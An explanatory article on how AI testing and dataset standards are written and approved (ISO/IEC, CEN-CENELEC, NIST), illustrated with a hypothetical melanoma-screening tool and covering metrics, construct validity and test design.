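# Technical standards for testing AI systems and assessing training datasets: what they need to specify

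## What is a technical standard for AI, and who writes them?

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements or guidance for repeated use. Standards fix the size of a sheet of paper, the thread of a screw and the way a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. They let a buyer in one country rely on a part or a measurement from another without asking how the seller made the part or took the measurement. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and the main international committee dates from 2017. AI standards cover vocabulary, the management of organisations that build or use AI, data quality and testing.

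Much of the common pattern comes from two Geneva organisations whose members are national standards bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which sets the drafting rules for their documents, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). A company's internal test manual doesn't meet this definition. Neither does a benchmark (a public set of test questions with a scoring rule) that a university laboratory has posted online, even if every AI developer reports a score on it.

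### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Drafters of standards use a few ordinary verbs in fixed senses. In a standard for a hypothetical tool that screens photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, "The developer shall record the camera used for each photograph" would be a requirement that anyone claiming conformity has to meet. With "should", the same sentence becomes a recommendation, and a developer who ignores it can still claim conformity. "The developer may use photographs from several hospitals" gives permission, and "Poor lighting can hide the edge of a lesion" is only a statement of fact. Drafters keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes its own standards, uses the verbs the same way, according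 to the copy of its style manual in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*.

The word "shall" defines only what counts as conformity, according to *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer who never claims to follow the document can ignore every "shall" in it without breaking a rule. The verbs also show how much a document requires. Most of the NIST draft is guidance, and Amironesei and Dunietz refer to its "few requirements."

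### Kinds of document

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and people outside the field tend to call all of them standards. They differ in what they may contain and how much agreement they need. The votes in the table follow the procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026), part 1 of the same Directives. "P-members" are the countries that have signed up to participate actively in a committee.

| Document | When a committee publishes it | What it may contain | Vote needed |
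|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The subject is mature and consensus exists | Requirements, recommendations, permissions | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or support for a full standard is lacking | The same | Two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently; it lasts six years at most | The same | Simple majority of P-members voting |
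| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to pass on information, such as a survey or the state of the art | Information only | Simple majority of P-members voting |

Most of these types of document exist for AI. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which defines basic AI vocabulary, is an International Standard. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, is a Technical Specification (ISO, 2025). A supplier can conform to it because a Technical Specification may contain requirements. ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, on the environmental sustainability of AI, is a Technical Report, so it has no requirements to conform to.

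### The bodies

The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology. ISO says that the American National Standards Institute provides SC 42's secretariat, and that SC 42 also advises other ISO and IEC committees dealing with products that use AI. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

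Europe has a parallel committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, founded it in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its members can adopt SC 42's documents, and they write their own where European law needs something different. Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents and 35 in development. A full European standard is labelled EN. ISO describes such standards as mandatory for CEN's members, so national standards bodies must adopt them, but companies don't have to follow them.

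NIST, a US government agency for measurement science, does not issue international standards, but since March 2025 it has tried to speed up their development with what it calls zero drafts. NIST says it picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then gives the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the project follows the ordinary ISO/IEC process, with NIST as one contributor among many. The pilot covers two topics. A public draft on the first, documentation of datasets and models, appeared in July 2026. Work on the second, testing, evaluation, verification and validation, had reached only the outline stage by the end of that month.

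IEEE works outside the ISO/IEC system but has a formal liaison with SC 42. Individual experts or organisations vote in its ballots, whereas countries vote in those of ISO and IEC. China writes national standards through technical committees under the Standardization Administration of China. Its information technology committee, TC 28, has a subcommittee for AI, and its cybersecurity committee, TC 260, has written security requirements for generative AI services. China is also active in SC 42, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists an expert from the Chinese national body as head of one of the working groups. China also has direct contact with Europe's JTC 21, whose chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, gave a keynote at a standardisation forum in Shanghai in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

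### How a draft becomes a standard

An ISO/IEC project begins with a proposal, usually from a national body. Two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) who vote must approve it, and in a larger committee at least five of them must name experts to do the work. Those experts form a working group and write a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft for comment, normally for eight weeks, and repeats this until the chair judges that there is consensus.

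Consensus here means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the standard. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders have to hear a determined opponent and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can go ahead if they fail.

The enquiry draft then goes to every national body for a 12-week vote. According to ISO, countries outside the committee may vote, and P-members must. To pass, the draft needs enough support among P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote, and 21 of the P-members are in favour. That is 70 per cent of P-members, which is enough. The nine P-members against make up 22.5 per cent of all 40 votes. The draft still passes if one of the other countries also votes against it, which brings the share to exactly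 a quarter, but fails if two do. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally puts a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached this approval stage after 36 months, a long time for AI, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. A committee that runs late or cannot agree can publish a Technical Specification instead, which skips the enquiry vote.

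Companies cannot vote on SC 42 standards, but their engineers sit in working groups and help shape their country's position, which gives firms that can spare the staff considerable influence over the wording. Organisations in liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, Consumers International and the benchmark consortium MLCommons, can comment on drafts and propose projects but cannot vote either.

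The European route is similar, with a public Enquiry followed by a Formal Vote. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to let AI drafts skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry is positive, as an exceptional and temporary measure. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the Enquiry are held over to the next version, so the first edition may not address a sound technical objection. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

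### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People in AI often use these four words interchangeably. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the second zero draft distinguishes between them, building on existing ISO definitions.

Evaluation is the broadest term. It means determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, using a defined and documented method. The method can be quantitative or qualitative, so interviews with users count. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks that a system was built to its specification, while validation checks that it serves its intended use, which requires knowing who will use the system and where. Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

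The melanoma tool illustrates the difference between testing, verification and validation. Suppose its specification requires it to read close-up images from a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that skin specialists use. The developer scores the tool on a fixed set of such images, which is testing, and finds that it meets the specification, which is verification. A clinic then buys the tool for general practitioners who photograph lesions with their phones. The tool may well fail validation for that use, even though the earlier result was correct.

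"Verification" in this sense is also weaker than formal verification in computer science, which is a mathematical proof that a program has a given property. NIST considers such proofs generally infeasible for large models and expects many evaluation results to be probabilistic.

The names of datasets are also confusing. Developers fit a model to training data, use validation data to tune it and choose between versions, and measure the finished model on test data, which it has not seen. The melanoma developer would divide the photographs into three groups before starting. If the developer used the same photographs for tuning and for the final measurement, the result would overstate the tool's performance, because the developer would have picked the version that happened to do best on them. Validation data therefore has little to do with validation, because it helps to build the model and cannot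 show that a clinic should use it. Test data is closer to testing, but a test also needs a procedure, and some tests do not measure whether answers are correct, such as sending a system many queries at once to see whether it copes.

### Four kinds of requirement

The requirements in a standard, marked by the word "shall", can apply to different things. Some concern an organisation's process. For example, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation sets its AI policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own work.

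Others concern a product's performance. In ISO/IEC's example, a requirement that a table withstand stated tests of stability and strength leaves the design to the maker, whereas "The table shall have four wooden legs" prescribes the design. An equivalent performance requirement for the melanoma tool would be to flag at least a stated share of melanomas.

A requirement can also govern a test method. For example, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adapts an existing series on software testing to AI and uses a system's risks to select suitable techniques. Finally, a requirement can govern what a developer documents, as in the templates for datasets and models in the NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz.

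Confusing these kinds of standard leads to bad purchases. A company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a tool that misses melanomas, because the standard sets no limit on missed melanomas. A test method alone produces a figure but doesn't set the figure a product must reach. ISO/IEC's general policy is to prefer performance requirements and to test the final product rather than regulate how it is made. The drafting rules allow exceptions, such as pressure vessels, where inspecting the manufacturing process can be necessary. They also warn that performance testing can be long and expensive. Many AI standards regulate process, which the general rules treat as the exception.

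### Conformity assessment and the force of a voluntary standard

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The maker can check and issue a declaration, a customer can check before buying, or an outside body can check and issue a certificate. An outside check is more credible only if the checker is competent and independent, so checkers have standards too. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. SC 42 is also developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems.

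ISO and IEC documents are voluntary, as ISO/IEC states, but a law or contract can make them compulsory by referring to them. A contract is the simpler route. If a hospital group requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its tender, every company that wants the business must meet the standard. Commercial pressure can have much the same effect without a contractual requirement, once enough competitors are certified and buyers begin to ask why one supplier is not.

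A law can encourage the use of a standard without requiring it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider may comply another way, but then has to show that it works. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems was EN 18286:2026, whose citation the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers the provider's quality management, so it is a standard for an organisation's process.

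## What must a requirement state before anyone can check it?

A requirement must let whoever checks conformity reach a definite yes or no. The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow only objectively verifiable requirements, so they exclude subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also exclude a requirement on how long a product will last if no known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee may be useful, but it doesn't replace such a test.

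If the check is a test, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the outline of its second zero draft, calls for a procedure that is specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable and relevant. The characteristic under test must also be operationalised, meaning turned into something that can be observed and counted. In practice, a second laboratory should be able to follow the written procedure and get much the same result without asking the first one what it did.

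"The skin-lesion tool shall be accurate" uses the right verb but meets none of these conditions. It doesn't specify which version of the tool, whose skin, what counts as a correct answer or how many correct answers are enough. Changing "accurate" to "at least 95 per cent accurate" gives the checker the wrong number.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose general practitioners photograph 10,000 skin lesions, one per patient, and 200 of them (2 per cent) are melanomas. A tool that never flags anything is right about all 9,800 harmless lesions, so it is 98 per cent accurate even though it misses all 200 melanomas.

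Better measures use four counts. True positives (TP) are melanomas the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless lesions it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless lesions it does not flag. If the melanoma tool flags 180 of the 200 melanomas and 1,960 of the 9,800 harmless lesions, then TP is 180, FN is 20, FP is 1,960 and TN is 7,840. The formulas below follow the ISO/IEC Technical Specification TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022).

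| Measure | Formula | Tool that never flags | Tool that flags everything | Melanoma tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all lesions classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 80.2% |
| Sensitivity, or recall: share of melanomas flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Specificity: share of harmless lesions left alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
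| Precision: share of flags that are melanomas | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 2.0% | 8.4% |

The tool that finds 180 cancers is almost 18 percentage points less accurate than the one that finds none. ISO/IEC warns in TS 4213 that accuracy alone can be the wrong measure to report when one class greatly outnumbers the other. It suggests macro-averaging as one alternative, calculating a measure for each class separately and taking the mean. The melanoma tool gets 90 per cent of melanomas and 80 per cent of harmless lesions right, for an average of 85 per cent. Both useless tools average 50 per cent.

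A requirement for "sensitivity for melanoma of at least 0.90" rules out the tool that never flags a lesion, but the tool that flags every lesion still passes. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, such as a minimum specificity of 0.80, which allows at most 1,960 false alarms among the 9,800 harmless lesions. The minimum for sensitivity is higher because a missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary referral. No formula supplies these values, because they depend on how much harm of each kind people will accept.

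### Completing the requirement

Even with both numbers in place, two testers could get very different results from the same tool if they test it on different patients. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,800 correct flags and 1,600 false alarms per 10,000 lesions. Precision, the share of flags that are melanomas, would be 52.9 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent in general practice. This arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but they can also differ between populations. For example, a specialist clinic may see more advanced melanomas, which are easier to recognise. The requirement therefore has to name the population, since a test on clinic patients doesn't show that the tool works in general practice.

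The tester also needs a reference diagnosis to compare the tool's answers with. Developers often call this the ground truth, although it can be wrong. Suppose the reference wrongly lists 1 per cent of the harmless lesions, 98 of them, as melanomas, and the tool flags a fifth of these, as it does other harmless lesions. The tester then finds about 200 flags among the 298 lesions listed as melanomas, and measured sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.67. When a condition is rare, a small error rate among the many healthy cases can add a large number of false cases to the few real ones. ISO/IEC notes that people who label medical data can differ significantly, and recommends establishing a strong ground truth. A requirement for this tool should go further and name the method, such as a biopsy that two pathologists read independently.

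Not every harmless-looking lesion gets a biopsy, and leaving out those that don't would turn a general-practice population into a selection of suspicious cases. The requirement can instead count a lesion as harmless if a skin specialist finds no melanoma at a check-up 12 months later. That makes the test slower and more expensive, and some patients won't come back.

The choice of photographs can also inflate the result. TS 4213 requires that test data contain no samples that overlap with the training data, and that developers use no information from the test set when they adjust a model's settings. The first rule doesn't clearly cover two different photographs of the same patient. ISO/IEC covers that problem under information leakage, in a recommendation and an example about recordings of Spanish speakers. A model meant to tell native from non-native speakers may recognise individual voices,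 so the same person should not appear in both training and test data. Because this is a recommendation, anyone who wants the same rule to be binding for skin patients needs to write it into the requirement with a "shall".

A model could also score well by learning to tell cameras apart, if specialists took most of the melanoma photographs with a dermatoscope and general practitioners took the harmless ones with phones. ISO/IEC calls this a channel effect, and its example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs by image resolution because all the cat pictures are sharp and none of the dog pictures are. One remedy is to balance the devices across the classes, but for the melanoma tool it is simpler to specify one type of dermatoscope for every photograph.

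The requirement should also specify the version of the system being tested and the threshold it uses. Many classifiers produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but causes more false alarms, so a developer could pass the test with one threshold and sell the tool with another. Cross-validation, a common way of estimating performance from a single dataset, does not assess the performance of the final model, as ISO/IEC warns. The developer divides the data into segments, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each segment has been left out once. Each round produces a different model, and developers typically train the final one afterwards on all the data.

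Finally, an acceptance criterion needs a decision rule for unclear cases. If the tool flags 179 of 200 melanomas, its sensitivity is 0.895, which meets a 0.90 threshold only if the tester rounds first. How the tester treats photographs that the tool rejects matters more. Suppose the tool rejects 1,000 photographs as blurred, including 20 of the melanomas, and flags 162 of the other 180. Its sensitivity is 0.90 if the tester excludes the rejected photographs and 0.81 if the tester counts the 20 melanomas as misses. The rule must also specify how to account for chance, since a tool with a true sensitivity below 0.90 can score above it on a sample of 200 melanomas.

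Put together, the requirement has seven parts:

| Part | Wording for the melanoma tool |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Version 2.1, with the threshold at which the developer sells it |
| Intended use | Helping general practitioners decide which adults to refer to a skin specialist |
| Property | Detection of melanoma without too many false alarms |
| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity, with each lesion counted once |
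| Procedure and conditions | 10,000 lesions from consecutive adult patients in general practice, none of whom appear in the training data; one photograph each through a stated type of dermatoscope; reference diagnosis by biopsy or 12-month check-up |
| Acceptance criterion and decision rule | Sensitivity of at least 0.90 and specificity of at least 0.80, both before rounding; a rejected photograph counts as a wrong answer; a stated rule for chance |
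| Evidence to keep | The tool's answer and the reference diagnosis for every lesion, with the version and test settings |

These parts can be in different clauses, or even different documents. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2026) separates the requirements for an object, the methods for checking it, and the rules for running an assessment scheme. It also lists the principle that requirements should be neutral about who does the checking. "The tool shall pass the developer's internal test" would be a poor requirement by that principle, because no customer or outside laboratory could check it independently.

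TS 4213 supplies a method but not a complete requirement. Its process has five steps: choose the classification task, specify the measures, carry out the evaluation, collect the model's output for each sample, and generate the results. Specifying the measures before the evaluation makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. ISO/IEC recommends that evaluators report the training settings chosen for each model and any known channel effects in the training data. The specification leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator because the right one depends on the use. Its warning about accuracy is in the introduction, which is not binding, so a hospital that wants sensitivity reported has to ask for it.

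ISO/IEC's draft *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* is due to replace the 2022 edition. It would turn the Technical Specification into a full International Standard and extend it to predicting quantities, grouping similar items and recommending products. ISO/IEC registered the draft for the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026.

### From a concept to a measure

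A careful test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Melanoma detection is fairly easy to measure by comparison, because a pathologist can usually tell whether a lesion was a melanoma. But sensitivity counts every melanoma equally. Two tools could both miss 20 of 200, and one of them might miss the 20 that grow fastest. If "good at detecting melanoma" means preventing deaths, that tool would be much worse than the other, even though their scores are equal.

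The step is longer for language models, where developers want to measure reasoning or harmlessness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Each step can go wrong. For example, a model may reason well but misread the question, or it may remember the answer from its training data.

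To look for such faults, experts can judge whether the test items cover all the important aspects of the concept, or researchers can check whether scores predict performance in real use. They can also compare the scores with those from other tests. Scores should agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and should not follow measures of something else (discriminant validity). For the melanoma tool, agreement with experienced skin specialists would be reassuring, but scores that followed the sharpness of the photographs would be a bad sign.

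To see how often benchmark designers deal with these problems, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of the rest, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each article. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area. The team made eight recommendations, shown here with related findings and examples:

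| Recommendation | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% of articles gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that phenomenon | 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answer formats, which can be difficult in themselves |
| Choose representative items | 12.3% relied only on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part |
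| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Models score markedly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | The original GSM8K work has no error analysis |
| Justify construct validity | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to |

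The first row means only about 41 per cent of the articles (0.782 × 0.522) gave a widely agreed definition. The third recommendation is easy to overlook when the test items seem sound. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators tend to use convenient numbers, so a system that scores well on them may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even so, coding errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16 per cent for statistical testing, which is fairly easy to spot in an article. Whether a definition is "contested" is a matter of judgement, so I would rely less on that percentage. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

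Validity also depends on what people do with a score. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from educational testing in which designers first state what they will test, who will use the result and how those users should interpret it. They then define the capability, choose items, set the test conditions, decide how many items to use and fix the scoring. At each step they must describe their choice, justify it and support it with evidence. Even single items need evidence. An earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite found that some of the supposed stereotypes in a stereotyping benchmark were true statements, such as one about a country's main religion, and a model's preference for a true statement is not evidence of prejudice.

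Some of this advice has reached government guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, repeats several items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators define what they measure, state what they exclude and measure the components of a concept separately.

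### Objectives that resist a precise test

Some objectives may never become precise enough to verify. NIST argues that evaluators often cannot specify the relevant factors or hold them constant, and that some requirements do not translate into testable criteria. It expects that evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated objectives, including some about ethical behaviour. Reducing such an objective to a number can also produce a false answer. In NIST's example, an organisation defines the security of an AI system as the security of its model. The test may be sound, but it leaves out the infrastructure around the model, so the result does not describe the system's security.

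Suppose the melanoma standard also contained the sentence "The tool shall explain its results clearly to doctors." A tester could show doctors an explanation and ask three multiple-choice questions about it. Different testers would get similar scores, but a doctor could answer all three correctly and still trust the tool when it is wrong. Long interviews would reveal more about how doctors use the explanations, but two interviewers might reach different conclusions. According to NIST, narrowing the concept can make results more reliable, but evaluators learn less about the system and validity can suffer. If the concept stays broad, fewer methods will work, and the evaluation can become slower, more expensive and less precise.

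The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that grading answers automatically can favour concepts that a machine can score easily over those that evaluators care about. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Exact matching is the easiest kind of scoring to automate, and it was by far the most common metric in the review of 445 benchmarks; 81.3 per cent used it at least in part.

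Evaluators can gather evidence about an objective even if it is hard to test precisely. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which evaluators can break into small metrics or leave as a broad idea and assess through a survey. A survey can even support a checkable requirement. For example, the standard could require that at least 80 of 100 doctors, drawn at random from practices that use the tool, rate its explanations as clear. Anyone could verify that result, but it would only show what doctors think, and people can misunderstand an explanation they find clear. The requirement should therefore say "rated as clear by doctors" rather than "clear".

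Expert judgement can also be tested for consistency. Suppose two specialists each rate 80 of 100 explanations as clear, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If they rated at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that TS 4213 mentions for ground truth, corrects for this and gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Clearer instructions or more raters might help. Even high agreement would not prove the experts right, since they could share the same mistake.

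Several partial measures are often better than one. The melanoma developer could combine the multiple-choice questions with the survey and count how often doctors overrule the tool when it is wrong. If all three results are good, the case for clear explanations is fairly strong. The developer should report the results separately, because a single average would hide a case where doctors praise the explanations but rarely catch the tool's mistakes. NIST also wants evaluators to document what they could not measure. For this tool, that might include whether doctors become worse at spotting melanoma themselves after years of relying on it.

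## What kinds of test can a standard call for?

The requirement for the melanoma tool depends on one test, which compares the tool's answers with the reference diagnoses of 10,000 lesions. A tool could pass this test and still change its answer when a doctor turns the camera, or attach a result to the wrong patient's file. Finding those faults requires other tests. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, explains how to choose them by applying an older series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

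Part 1 of the older series introduces the concepts. Part 2 describes test processes at three levels: setting the organisation's general approach to testing, managing a particular round of tests, and designing and running those tests. Part 3 covers documents such as test plans and reports, and part 4 covers techniques for designing test cases. Anyone who claims conformity with TS 42119-2 has to follow parts 2 and 3, because two of its "shall" sentences refer to them. Part 4 is only a source of techniques to choose from. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can conform even if its tool scores badly in the tests.

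### Starting from risks

Testers who follow the 29119 series begin by listing what could go wrong. They judge how severe and how likely each consequence is, combine the two into a level of exposure, rank the risks, and decide what to do about each one. ISO/IEC doesn't prescribe a scale, but a common method is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. If the melanoma tool's developer gives "misses melanomas on dark skin" 5 for severity and 3 for likelihood, its exposure is 15. "Runs slowly on old computers" might get 2 and 4, for an exposure of 8, so the developer would test for it later or less thoroughly. Multiplication ranks a rare but fatal fault (5 × 1) level with a common but trivial one (1 × 5), so a careful team would test for every potentially fatal fault, whatever its score.

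Testing can't deal with every risk. ISO/IEC gives the example of a shortage of trained program designers, and notes that an organisation may also accept a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. Treating one risk can increase another, as lowering the melanoma tool's threshold would.

The method also depends on somebody thinking of each risk. ISO/IEC suggests working through the system's functions and using checklists of quality characteristics. This helps, but two competent teams could still list different risks for the same tool. Both could conform to TS 42119-2 after running quite different tests, so a buyer can't compare their products from the claim of conformity alone.

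### Levels and types of test

A test level describes which part of the system is being tested. Ordinary software has four common levels: unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. ISO/IEC adds data quality testing and model testing for AI and places them between unit and integration testing. The examples below are for the melanoma tool.

| Level | What the tester examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
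| Unit | A small piece of ordinary code | The routine that shrinks a photograph keeps its proportions |
| Data quality | The data behind the model | Diagnoses in the training data match the biopsy reports |
| Model | The trained model on its own | Sensitivity and specificity on 10,000 lesions |
| Integration | The connections between components | The result returns to the right patient's file |
| System | The complete tool | It still responds when 50 clinics use it at once |
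| Acceptance | The tool in its users' hands | General practitioners can use it during a normal appointment |

A test type checks a quality, such as security, accessibility or correct function, and testers can apply the same type at several levels. For example, they could measure the speed of the model alone and then of the complete tool. ISO/IEC also has specialist test types for data, including one for whether the data is representative, but TS 42119-2 leaves the detailed data measures to other standards.

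"Testing" has a broader meaning here than in NIST's outline, because ISO/IEC includes static testing, in which people or programs examine something without running it. For example, two skin specialists who reread the labels on the training photographs are doing static testing. Dynamic testing means running the system and observing what it does.

ISO/IEC calls it essential to repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in use. The incoming data can change and make the model perform worse, which engineers call concept drift. If clinics replace their dermatoscopes, for example, the original test result may no longer hold even though the model hasn't changed.

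### The companion parts

Part 3 of the 42119 series will cover verification and validation analysis. In a draft, ISO/IEC (2025) uses this term for formal methods (mathematical proof), simulation and evaluation, all of which complement testing. Simulation is most useful for machines such as self-driving cars, because a developer can repeat a near-collision thousands of times without endangering anyone. National bodies voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee that October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second version for formal approval on 6 February 2026.

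Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 and plans guidance on identifying attack methods, running the exercise and reporting the findings. Part 8 covers assessing systems that answer written prompts with text. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarks and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. Its scope includes requirements as well as guidance, but ISO/IEC still lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. In the meantime, chatbot developers can apply the general process in TS 42119-2, but they have to choose their own prompts, settings and scoring.

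### When nobody knows the right answer

To tell whether an output is correct, a tester needs a source of correct answers, which software testers call an oracle. A calculator has a good one, since anyone can work out a sum another way. The melanoma tool's oracle is the reference diagnosis. Many AI systems have nothing comparable. A long summary of a legal case, for example, has no single correct version. In the draft of part 3, ISO/IEC describes a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, which developers have tested among human drivers. As more of the other cars drive themselves, it becomes hard to say in advance what the right behaviour is.

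Metamorphic testing avoids part of this problem by checking how two outputs relate to each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, even though the correct output is unknown. For example, rotating a photograph of a skin lesion by 90 degrees should not change whether a tool flags it as melanoma. If it does, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Rotating each of 10,000 photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the developer 30,000 comparisons, none of which requires a diagnosis.

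A relation can predict that the output will stay the same or that it will change only in a certain direction. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a planned standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives examples of both from CheckList, a method for testing language software (ISO/IEC, 2025). Swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post, should leave the output unchanged. If a positive phrase is added to a product review, a program that rates the review's mood should not become noticeably less confident that the review is positive.

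The relation that a metamorphic test checks has to be true for the task, and finding good ones takes expertise. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Doctors use colour to recognise melanoma, so a tool might be right to change its answer when the colours in a lesion photograph shift slightly. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes. A tool that never flags anything passes every rotation test. A standard can use these tests to supplement sensitivity and specificity, but they can't replace comparing the tool's answers with real diagnoses.

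### How much do the tests cover?

A developer also needs to know how much of the possible range the tests have reached. Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests exercise at least once, so a coverage figure means little without the list. Testers often make the list by dividing inputs into groups that the system should treat alike, a technique called equivalence partitioning. They then test at least one input from each group. Boundary value analysis tests inputs at the edges of these groups. If the melanoma tool should reject photographs less than 1,000 pixels wide, the tester tries widths of 999 and 1,000.

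The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose the developer identifies ten conditions that might affect the melanoma tool, such as skin tone, age, body site, lighting and focus, and divides each into four values. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one a minute, testing them all would take almost two years.

Pairwise testing covers every combination of values for each pair of conditions, but not every combination for three or more conditions. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 720. A single test case sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of the 720. Covering them all takes at least 16 cases, and a practical set has a few dozen because some combinations appear in more than one case. Software can generate such a set in seconds.

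The saving assumes that one or two conditions are enough to cause a fault. But a fault might appear only when three occur together, such as dark skin, poor light and the sole of the foot. Thirty test cases can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 combinations of three values (120 triples of conditions with 64 combinations each), which is less than half. The developer could add cases for the combinations that specialists consider dangerous.

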